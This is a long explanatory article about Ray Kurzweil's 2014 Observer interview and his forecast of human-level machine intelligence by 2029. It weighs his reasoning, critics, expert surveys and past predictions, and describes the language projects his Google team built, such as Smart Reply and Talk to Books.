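# Ray Kurzweil's 2014 Observer interview and the forecast that machines would outsmart humans by 2029

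## What Kurzweil told the Observer in February 2014

In February 2014 the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published Carole Cadwalladr's interview with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. The headline was "Are the robots about to rise? Google's new director of engineering thinks so…". Kurzweil repeated a forecast he had first published 15 years earlier, that by 2029 computers would be able to do what people can do and would then overtake them. He also described his work at Google, which was to get computers to understand language. The Japan Times' *Computers to top humans by 2029* (2014) soon condensed the interview into a news report, and Edie Lush wrote a column about it, *Get ready for Singularity*, for The Week.

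Kurzweil was 66. In the 1970s he led development of the first software that could read print in any ordinary font, and his company built it into a machine that read aloud to blind people. He later founded companies that made music synthesizers and speech recognition software. By 2014 many readers knew him for his books about the future, especially *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

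A later book, *How to Create a Mind* (2012), led to the job. According to *Deep learning* (2013), an extract from MIT Technology Review, Kurzweil met Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, in July 2012, after Page had read a draft. Kurzweil wanted to start a company to build a computer that could understand language and draw inferences from it. Page was willing to share some of Google's data and computing power but thought this would be very hard to arrange for an outside firm, so he suggested that Kurzweil join Google instead. Kurzweil had only ever worked at his own companies. He told the Observer that Page had urged him to "Do it here", offering the independence of his own company along with "Google-scale resources".

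The headline misleads in two small ways. It calls Kurzweil new, but TechRadar's *Futurist Raymond Kurzweil joins Google* had reported his hiring in December 2012, 14 months before the interview (the MIT Technology Review extract has him starting in January). It also suggests that Google had one director of engineering, when Kurzweil was *a* director of engineering, as TechRadar wrote when he was hired and Dice, a technology jobs site, wrote in its report of the interview. Hartmut Neven, who worked on quantum computing at Google, signed *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2013) with the same title and still used it in *Hardware Initiative at Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2014), seven months after the interview. Kurzweil ran a project at Google, not all of its engineering, and his forecasts were his own rather than company policy.

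### The claims

The boldest claim was that by 2029 computers would do everything humans do, "only better". That is Cadwalladr's paraphrase, as is the accompanying list of abilities: understanding what we say, learning from experience, making jokes, telling stories and even flirting. Kurzweil had already been saying much the same in his own words. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he answered "I've consistently said 2029". He added that computers were already superior at logic and that humans kept an edge only in emotional intelligence, which included being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly. *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2014), a press item from the month before the interview, reports him telling Wired that the 2029 date covered "getting the joke" too. The forecast as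 he stated it therefore requires machines to match humans in emotional intelligence as well as in logic.

"Only better" also has a basis in his writing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that a computer which reaches the human level "will necessarily soar past it" because it can pass what it has learned to other machines in seconds, remember billions of facts exactly, and run on circuits far faster than neurons. Lush's column went further by attributing to him a prediction of "consciousness" by 2029, which is a different claim and much harder to check. In the two interviews above, Kurzweil was talking about abilities.

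Cadwalladr also reported Kurzweil's view that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if it can impersonate a human. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur who had bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass by 2029, stressed in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that text is the only information the parties share. The test's difficulty depends heavily on its rules. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil complained that Turing had said very little about how to run the test, and doubted that the 15 minutes he remembered from the paper would be enough. The figure in Turing's paper is five minutes. The forecast that a computer "will pass the Turing test" could mean that a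 chatbot will fool a casual judge for five minutes or that it will hold out for hours against experts, which is much harder.

The article gave a larger number for 2045, when computers would be a billion times more powerful than all the human brains on Earth. Kurzweil dates the singularity to that year. The word comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function goes to infinity, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the novelist Vernor Vinge had both applied it to technological progress before him. Kurzweil's 2001 essay defines it as technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it ruptures human history, though he concedes that growth would stay finite and only look infinite to people living through it. His version is distinctive because he expects people to keep up by connecting their brains to computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him saying that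 we will multiply our "effective intelligence a billion fold" in this way.

The Observer's figure of a billion follows from Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that $1,000 of computing would equal all human brains together by about 2049. A trillion dollars' worth of such machines would then have a billion times that capacity. The claim is therefore about raw processing power, not directly about how wise or useful the machines would be.

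Kurzweil expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity in 10 to 15 years, or between 2024 and 2029. He explained the idea in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). Each year you live uses up a year of your remaining life expectancy, but medical progress gives back about four months, by his 2024 estimate. Once it gives back a full year, your remaining life expectancy stops shrinking. You could still die in an accident, so this falls short of immortality. By 2024 he expected escape velocity between 2029 and 2035.

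The nearest-term claim was about Google. Cadwalladr wrote that its search engine would know the answer to your question before you asked it. Kurzweil's quoted words to her were more modest. He wanted computers to read everything on the web and every page of every book, and then hold an intelligent dialogue with the user. Lush quotes him describing the stronger version on another occasion, an assistant that watches what you read, write, say and hear and volunteers the name of the actor you were trying to remember.

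Finally, he told the Observer that he was "pretty much at the median of what AI experts think" and that his views were "not radical anymore". This is a claim about other people's opinions in 2014, so readers can check it against surveys from the time.

### Where 2029 came from

Cadwalladr remarked that when Kurzweil began forecasting a 2029 pass, the fax machine had not been invented. That is wrong by decades. The forecast goes back to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, when fax machines were already old office equipment. Even his first book, which he wrote in the 1980s and which ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, came after the fax machine was invented. Kurzweil and the publisher's note in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, both give 1999 as the starting point.

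Kurzweil's original wording is milder than the later summaries. His 1999 book predicted widespread reports in 2019 of computers passing the Turing test, though not under rigorous conditions. It predicted that by 2029 machines would pass "routinely", and that people would still be arguing about whether machine intelligence equaled human intelligence.

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, technology improves exponentially, by a constant multiple in each period, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Any one technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its physical limits. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over at about that point, so the overall trend continues. He regards Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip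 doubles about every two years, as the latest of five such stages in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

His evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, plotted by how much speed $1,000 would buy. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. He also offered a small model in which computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), and W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Nobody has measured W, and the model's assumptions more or less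 guarantee its result, so the argument depends on the chart.

Kurzweil has also described the chart's shape differently over the years. In 2001 he stressed that the points curved upward on a logarithmic scale rather than forming a straight line, meaning that the doubling time was getting shorter. On Science Friday in 2024 he called the same trend "an absolutely straight line", meaning that the doubling time was constant. The figures he gave there, 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count, imply a doubling about every 18 months over the 81 years he mentioned. That is still very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he relied on in 2001.

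To predict when machines would reach human level from a trend in computing, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. The 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach this by 2010 and a $1,000 machine to do so between 2020 and 2023. The 2005 book used 10^16, and his timeline in Computerwoche, a German trade paper, forecast that $1,000 would buy that much capacity in 2020 and the capacity of a thousand brains by 2030.

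In 2024 he told Science Friday he had figured that matching a human took "about a trillion calculations per second", and that this would arrive in 2029. A trillion (10^12) is 10,000 times lower than the 2005 estimate. Making up that difference takes more than 13 doublings, or about 13 years if computing doubles annually and about 20 at the slower pace. Kurzweil has long argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter because exponential growth soon makes them up, which is reasonable for a factor of ten but not for 10,000. On his own 2001 curve, a $1,000 computer would have reached a trillion calculations per second around 2010, nearly two decades before his 2029 date.

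He may have meant a trillion calculations per second *per dollar*, the unit he had used a moment before. That makes much better sense, because going from 135 billion to a trillion takes about three doublings, which at the long-run pace would happen around 2028. $1,000 would then buy 10^15 calculations per second, within a factor of ten of the 2005 figure.

The pace also decides how much extra computing the forecast could count on when the Observer ran its interview. Fortune quotes Kurzweil telling an audience that information technologies were doubling in power every year, and that this multiplies them by 1,000 in a decade. Over the 15 years from 2014 to 2029, modest differences in the doubling time compound into very large differences in the result:

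| Computing per dollar doubles every | Doublings, 2014 to 2029 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 7.5 | about 180 times |
| 16 months | 11.25 | about 2,400 times |
| 12 months | 15 | about 33,000 times |

Kurzweil's essay calls brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* reproduces, he wrote that the hardware would be available for $1,000 by 2020, while the software "will take longer, to around 2030". His curve therefore gives only the hardware date of around 2020, and the remaining years to 2029 are his judgment of how long people would take to develop the software.

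Kurzweil was optimistic mainly because he thought engineers could copy the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarizes the argument from his 2005 book that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of scan databases both double every year, and that working models follow soon after the tools. This assumes that understanding keeps pace with data, which is much less certain than a price trend, because someone with a detailed map of a circuit need not know what the circuit does. By the time of the O'Keefe interview, Kurzweil had a partial answer. He held that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, repeats one module of roughly 100 neurons about 300 million times, all running the same algorithm. If that is right, there is far less to copy than the brain's size suggests. He acknowledged that this view ran against the spirit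 of much of neuroscience, where researchers look for different algorithms in different regions.

The 2001 essay also mentions a route that needs no brain scans. Engineers could train very large neural networks (programs loosely modeled on the brain's connections) to understand language, then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Kurzweil expected computers to be reading and understanding text on their own by the second decade of the century. This approach resembles the project he described to the Observer.

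## How the forecast was received, and Kurzweil's record at the time

Other outlets soon retold the interview and tended to make the forecast more dramatic. The Independent's *Robots will be smarter than us all by 2029* replaced Kurzweil's computers with robots that would overtake us within 15 years. Its headline also presented this as a warning from him, although he was looking forward to it. In *Google punta su robot super intelligenti*, from the Italian news site FIRSTonline, the robots outsmart even the smartest humans. But Kurzweil's benchmark was the Turing test, which a program can pass without a body, so robots were the wrong thing for readers to watch for.

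The "consciousness" that Edie Lush announced for 2029 in The Week is a weaker claim than it first appears. She explained it as the point when machines "have learned to make their own decisions", and a chess program already decides on its own moves.

Maureen Dowd went furthest, in the New York Times column *Silicon Valley Sharknado* that July. Dowd (2014) described Kurzweil as running a "Manhattan project" at Google to match human intelligence by 2029. This mixes up his job, which was about language, with a forecast he had published 13 years before Google hired him. Dowd also described the singularity as the moment in 2045 when computers overtake human brains. Kurzweil expects computers to overtake brains from 2029 onward, and to merge with them in 2045.

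### The critics

Cadwalladr's article quoted two people who had been arguing with Kurzweil for years, the biologist PZ Myers and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

Myers disputed Kurzweil's claim that engineers would soon reverse-engineer the brain. Kurzweil had argued that the design of the brain must be in the genome, that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that roughly half of this concerns the brain. That would make the design about as long as a million lines of computer code, which is within the reach of a large software team. Myers objected in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that a short genome doesn't imply a simple brain, because the genome is not a program for a brain. It specifies proteins, and a brain develops as those proteins and the cells they form interact with one another and with their surroundings.

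Kurzweil protested that he had said two decades, not the one decade Myers had reported. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that this made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any particular date beyond "exponential growth". That criticism is about right for the software but a little unfair on the hardware, for which Kurzweil did have a calculation.

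Lanier told Dowd that translation programs match phrases that human translators have already written, so what looks like an artificial brain is "a giant mash-up of real brains", and the people who supply the material go unpaid. This is a serious point about credit and money, but it hardly counts against the forecast, since a machine built out of human writing could still pass the Turing test. Lanier also said that we don't understand how brains work, "so we can't build one", which is an objection to the forecast itself.

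Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves had made that case at greater length in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were disputing the 2045 date, so if they were right, the 2029 forecast would fail by a wide margin. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

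Allen and Greaves thought that the first route, duplication, would need a massive acceleration in neuroscience, but they expected progress to slow. They described a "complexity brake," in which scientists need more specialized knowledge for each further advance in understanding a natural system. They thought duplication would not get around this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with bird flight. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate a bird flying, because you also need to know how the parts work together. On building from scratch, they pointed out that AI programs were brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill in any other game.

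Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, first complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was attacking. On software, he cited a report to the US president about a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. On the brain, he relied on the small size of the genome and the repetition in the brain's circuits.

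The software example is good evidence that algorithms can improve as fast as chips. It is weaker evidence for the forecast, because it shows a well-defined problem being solved faster, whereas Allen and Greaves were worried about finding out how to do things that no program could do at all. The dispute over the brain has mattered less than either side expected. Most of the progress since then has come from the third route, as engineers trained large neural networks on human writing without first understanding how the brain works.

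### Was he near the median of experts?

A survey from shortly before the interview can test Kurzweil's claim to be at the median of AI experts. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, wrote to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI meant to match the full range of human abilities), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than a typical person does them. They then asked by what year respondents would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it exists, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported these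 medians:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Kurzweil's date came 11 years before the overall median and 21 years before the median for the most cited researchers. His view was not on the fringe, though, since the typical respondent put the chance at 10% by 2022 and so presumably somewhat higher by 2029.

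The overall figure probably also makes his forecast look closer to expert opinion than it was. Only 31% of those invited replied, and 72 of the 170 replies came from participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences, who believe in the goal and gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never", although only seven people did so for the 50% question.

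Kurzweil may have meant only that machines would pass the Turing test, which might happen before they can do most jobs. Müller and Bostrom thought a machine that met their definition would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test. But they also cite an earlier poll that asked about the test directly. The 21 participants, at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, gave 2040 as the median year for even odds of a machine passing, 11 years later than Kurzweil's date.

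His other remark, that his views were "not radical anymore", is better supported. Kurzweil has often said that at a Stanford meeting not long after his 1999 book, a show of hands found that most of the experts present thought human-level machines would take far longer than 30 years. A meeting of that kind did take place. Wikipedia's *Douglas Hofstadter* lists Kurzweil on a panel with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Bill Joy, among others, but records no vote. Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who moderated the panel, said at a Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 that he doubted the singularity would come in the foreseeable future.

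A proper count exists from another meeting that year, a Dartmouth College conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research. The organizers never published it, but Müller and Bostrom obtained it from them. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 participants chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Only 7% expected it within 25 years. The Dartmouth question was stricter than the later one and went to different people, so the two polls do not measure a change of opinion, but they suggest that Kurzweil remembered the earlier skepticism correctly.

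### How good was his record?

Newspapers treated Kurzweil's past successes as a reason to believe him. The Independent mentioned two, both from his first book. He had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He had also predicted that the internet, then a small academic network, would link the whole world. The internet prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers, as the science journalist John Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

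Most of the argument has been about the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil graded them himself twice in 2010, first in a short note that Rennie quotes and then at length, as Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. In 2012 Alex Knapp reviewed twelve of them for Forbes, and The New Atlantis, a journal critical of Kurzweil, was glad that somebody had. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, tried to settle the matter by splitting the list into 172 statements and giving them in random order to nine volunteers. A second group of volunteers graded them separately on a website called Youtopia. It is hard to believe that all these people were reading the same book:

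| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Knapp, 2012 | 12 | 8% (one) | most |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil blamed his poor score on the selection of predictions. In his answer to Knapp, reprinted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he called the Forbes headline "itself blatantly inaccurate" and insisted that all 147 predictions be counted. That's a fair complaint about a sample of twelve, but it can't explain the volunteers' scores, because between them they covered the whole list.

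Some of Kurzweil's predictions were worded loosely enough for him to count them as true on a generous reading. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods pinned to their blouses. He also marked as true that three-dimensional chips were in common use, though his own essay cites a forecast that one leading type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie criticized such readings, using Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would "disappear" by 2010 as an example. He pointed out that if smartphones were enough to make that prediction true, it was already true when Kurzweil made it.

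Even the number of predictions is a matter of choice, as the change from 108 to 147 within a year shows. Kurzweil had predicted that roads for long-distance travel would be intelligent and that local roads would remain conventional. One participant in Armstrong's exercise marked the first part false and the second true. Counting them as two predictions gives a score of 50%, even though the only interesting part of the forecast was wrong.

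Kurzweil's record also depends on how late a prediction can come true and still count. He counted predictions as "essentially correct" if they were only a few years from coming true, because the book had dealt in decades. Armstrong's volunteers allowed until 2011. Kurzweil had also expected a US company to be worth more than $1 trillion by 2009, and Apple became the first in August 2018. He was right about where the economy was heading, but nine years off on the date. That is more than "a few" years, though someone who thinks in decades could still call it a near miss. A critic writing in 2012 would have had no reason to give the prediction any credit.

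The volunteers had less at stake than Kurzweil, so their scores are probably the better guide, though some may not have known about obscure products that already existed. Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance for predictions this specific, and concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. However, nobody has a good estimate of how an informed person writing in 1999 would have done on the same questions, so it is hard to say how impressive 42% is.

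Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The results were worse, with the volunteers judging about a quarter of the statements true or weakly true and about two thirds false or weakly false. The statement that the human underclass would still be an issue scored best. Predictions about virtual reality lowered the results most, including one that an "all-enveloping tactile environment" would be widely available and fully convincing.

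These averages combine predictions about software with those about hardware and biology, but the 2029 forecast is mostly about software. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post looked through the 2019 list and found that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and everyday machine translation had arrived just in time, and neural networks were in wide use, which few people would have predicted in 1999.

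### The chatbot that "passed" in June 2014

Four months after the interview, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test at an event in London. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to overlook its poor English and gaps in its knowledge. After five-minute text chats, 10 of 30 judges took it for a human. The organizers had set the pass mark at 30%, based on a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Turing meant this as a forecast of progress and never called it a pass mark.

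Kurzweil rejected the claim on his website, although his 1999 book had predicted such reports for 2019, five years later. He had chatted with Eugene and found that it lost track of the conversation, repeated itself word for word and gave non sequiturs. He also objected to the chatbot's persona, a child writing in a second language, and to the five-minute limit, since his own bet with Mitchell Kapor required interviews lasting hours.

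## The plan to make Google understand language, and what came of it

Kurzweil's one-sentence job description at Google was to "bring natural language understanding to Google", the business magazine CSQ reported in 2015. Natural language understanding means getting a computer to work with the meaning of a text as well as its words. In 2014 a search engine could find pages containing "red" and "Volvo", but you had to read them yourself.

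Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google* reprints what Kurzweil told the Observer about his plan to have computers read the web and every book. He aimed to go beyond Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. He thought Watson read each page poorly but made up for it by reading a great many. A person who reads that John sold his red Volvo to Mary knows that she now owns the car and that he probably has some of her money. Watson would not understand that ownership had changed. Kurzweil's team would "actually encode that" for tens of billions of pages.

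This was a little unfair to Watson. *IBM Watson technology at work and the impact on BIG DATA* (Koester, 2012) gave the example of a clue about an explorer whose arrival in India Portugal celebrated in May 1898, on its 400th anniversary. A keyword search might return a sentence about a man named Gary who arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal. Watson could find a sentence about Vasco da Gama landing at Kappad Beach in May 1498 by subtracting 400 years, treating "landed in" as a paraphrase of "arrival in", and looking up where Kappad Beach is. That is inference of a sort, although separate components handled the dates, paraphrases and places.

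Kurzweil also said that Watson had read "the 200m pages of Wikipedia". That figure is right for Watson's whole library but about 90 times too high for Wikipedia, which Koester put at 2.25 million pages. IBM also described the 200 million pages as the equivalent of everything Watson had loaded, in a technical blog post from the week of the match. The English Wikipedia then had 3.5 million articles. The error doesn't weaken Kurzweil's argument, since even 200 million is tiny compared with tens of billions.

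His promise to "encode" meaning is less clear. It could mean that engineers would write rules by hand, such as "if X sells Y to Z, then Z owns Y", as the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had been doing for decades in a project named Cyc. Or it could mean that a neural network would learn from examples to turn sentences into numbers that reflect their meaning, which AI researchers also call encoding. The Volvo example suggests rules, but Kurzweil went on to talk about teaching the computer, which suggests learning. He had recommended combining the two in *How to Create a Mind*.

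### The theory Kurzweil brought with him

That book also sets out the theory of the brain behind the plan. The theory builds on the repeating modules of the neocortex that Kurzweil had described to O'Keefe. Each module learns to recognize a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. When you read, the lowest modules respond to strokes, such as a vertical line or a curve. They send their output to modules that recognize letters, which send theirs to modules that recognize words.

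Signals also travel downward. If you have read A, P, P and L, the module for "apple" primes the module for E, so you can read the word even if the last letter is smudged. Kurzweil thought that more levels of the same arrangement could account for nearly all thought. The hierarchy develops through experience, so a computer copy, like a newborn, could do very little until it had been exposed to enough patterns.

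Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, criticized the book in a New Yorker article titled "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind", which he discussed with Danaylov (2012) in *Gary Marcus on AI*. Marcus thought that only the theory's name was new. The neocognitron, a model of vision from 1980, was similar in spirit, and the inventor Jeff Hawkins had been promoting an even more similar theory. Marcus also wanted to see a working computer model, and he pointed out that similar programs had often performed poorly. Kurzweil's book does offer some anatomical evidence, that connections in the neocortex form a regular grid, but this doesn't substitute for a working model. The email software that his team later built at Google comes closer to one.

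Other critics objected to the plan itself. According to *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail*, a post by moon_unit2 on the discussion site Slashdot, the MIT researcher Boris Katz argued that human intelligence comes from a lifetime of experiencing the world, which a computer can't get by processing text. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel joked that Kurzweil's method came down to building something that can learn and then giving it things to learn. That description is thin as a theory of the brain, but it fairly summarizes how engineers later built large language models.

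### Smart Reply

In May 2016 it looked as though the team's first product would be a chatbot. Engadget's *Google and Ray Kurzweil are making chatbots together* (2016) reported that one of several in development was named Danielle, after a character in an unpublished novel by Kurzweil. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzeil's Google Team Is Building Intelligent Chatbots* reported that people would also be able to make their own by feeding in a large sample of their writing, such as a blog. A year later the team brought a more modest feature to Gmail, which suggested three short replies to an email.

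Even that was not originally Kurzweil's idea. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which engineers from Gmail and Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, had built for an email app called Inbox. Their neural network read an email one word at a time and kept a running memory of it. It then estimated, again word by word, how likely various stored replies were. It soon helped with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on their phones, but it needed a lot of computing.

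Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the core of this system with something much simpler. Kurzweil was the last of the nine authors, and two of the others had worked on the original. The new version relied on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a longer piece of text, arranged so that related meanings lie close together. The system worked in five steps:

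1. It split the email into short word sequences, such as "did you" or "the document", and looked up an embedding of 320 numbers for each.
2. It added these embeddings together, so that an email of any length became one list of 320 numbers.
3. A neural network turned the sum into a new list of 500 numbers. A separate network did the same for each possible reply.
4. It scored each pairing of email and reply with a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
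5. It searched a stored set of common replies for the highest scores and picked a few that differed in meaning.

The second step adds the embeddings together, which discards their order. If the system had used only single words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have had identical sums. Word pairs mostly solve this, since "dog bites" and "man bites" have different embeddings.

A simplified example with lists of only two numbers shows how the scoring works. The first number measures how much a text concerns meetings, and the second how much it concerns documents. The numbers in a real network don't have such clear labels. The email "Can we meet on Tuesday?" might be (0.9, 0.1), the reply "Tuesday works for me" (0.8, 0.2), and the reply "I've attached the file" (0.1, 0.9). The first reply scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The second scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the system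 ranks the first reply higher.

The networks learned from about 300 million real pairs of emails and replies, minus 5% that the researchers held back for testing. The final model trained on 50 pairs at a time, treating each email's own reply as the right answer and the other 49 as wrong. To turn scores into probabilities, it raised the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divided each result by their total. In the toy example, this gives 2.10 and 1.20, so the right reply gets 2.10 out of 3.30, or about 64%. Training adjusts the embeddings and both networks to raise that probability toward 100%.

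Keeping the two networks separate made the system fast. A reply's list of numbers doesn't depend on the email, so Google could compute the lists for all the stored replies in advance. The researchers had started with a single network that took in email and reply together. It was slightly more accurate with the same training setup, but it had to run again for every stored reply. Henderson and colleagues recorded how each change affected the share of suggestions that users clicked and the time they took to appear:

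| Version | Clicks, relative to the original system | Delay, relative to the original system |
|---|---|---|
| One network scores every stored reply | too slow to try on users | 500% |
| Dot products make a shortlist, which one network then scores | 67% | 10% |
| Extra points for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| Better training sample, plus separate scores for parts of the email such as the subject line | 104% | 10% |
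| Dot products only | 104% | 2% |
| Faster search through the stored replies | 104% | 1% |

The extra points for common replies corrected a side effect of the training, in which the system had learned to avoid those replies because they appeared so often among the wrong answers. When asked "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed", though people were more likely to click "Yes, I did."

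On the emails kept back for testing, the final model picked the true reply from 100 candidates 52% of the time, against 1% for guessing. The other 99 were random and many must have been about something else entirely, so the score is less impressive than it sounds, though the test also counted it as a mistake when the model chose a different reply that would have done just as well. Clicks are better evidence, and users clicked the new suggestions about as often as the old ones. Google could produce the new ones 100 times faster, a real engineering success that improved efficiency more than understanding.

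Smart Reply also gave little support to Kurzweil's theory of the brain. Henderson and colleagues credited *How to Create a Mind* for the idea of a hierarchy, and *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) presented the design as inspired by how people understand language. But the hierarchy had two levels, one that scored each part of the email separately and one that combined the results. Nearly all neural networks have layers, and this one had no counterpart to the downward signals in Kurzweil's account of reading. A simple network can match emails to replies whether or not the brain works as he thinks, so Smart Reply was not the test that Marcus had asked for.

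In the book, Kurzweil had also favored other tools, especially hidden Markov models, a statistical method he knew from speech recognition, and had shown little enthusiasm for neural networks. The search step still used one of his favorites, vector quantization, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed catalogue.

### Talk to Books and the Universal Sentence Encoder

In April 2018 Kurzweil's group applied the same method to books. Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018) announced a website in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* where you typed a question or a statement and got back sentences from more than 100,000 books. The model had trained on a billion pairs of sentences from conversations, and it looked for sentences that were good responses to yours, with "no dependence on keyword matching". Kurzweil and Bernstein warned that a sentence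 could match well and still be out of context.

This was the closest Kurzweil came to his stated plan of having computers read every book and answer questions. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it for *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019). They asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and six of the 20 answers correctly named Judas. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", 10% of the answers named him. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. The model evidently depended on the wording more than Google had suggested.

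Marcus and Davis also asked Talk to Books who the oldest Supreme Court justice was in 1980. No sentence in the collection gave the answer, and the system could not work it out from the justices' ages. Better embeddings would not have removed this limit, because a system designed only to quote existing sentences can't combine facts from several of them. This was the Volvo problem again, since Kurzweil wanted the computer to draw conclusions that the text leaves unstated.

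Google closed Talk to Books in June 2023. Google Research's *How It Works* now suggests that visitors try Bard, the chatbot Google had launched that spring. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Google just added Talk to Books to its ever growing product graveyard*, the company called the experiment a success and said its methods had gone into Shopping, Maps, Gmail and other products. Neowin also noted that users had lost a tool that returned only passages from real books, whereas Bard sometimes made things up.

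The group's most useful work was probably the model behind the site, which it released for free. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), with Kurzweil again the last author, describes the model, which turns any English sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. Part of its training used the idea that sentences mean similar things if they attract similar replies, which Yang and Tar (2018) explained in *Advances in Semantic Textual Similarity*. "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" share almost no words, but "I am 20 years old" answers both. "How are you?" looks much more like the first question but gets quite different answers.

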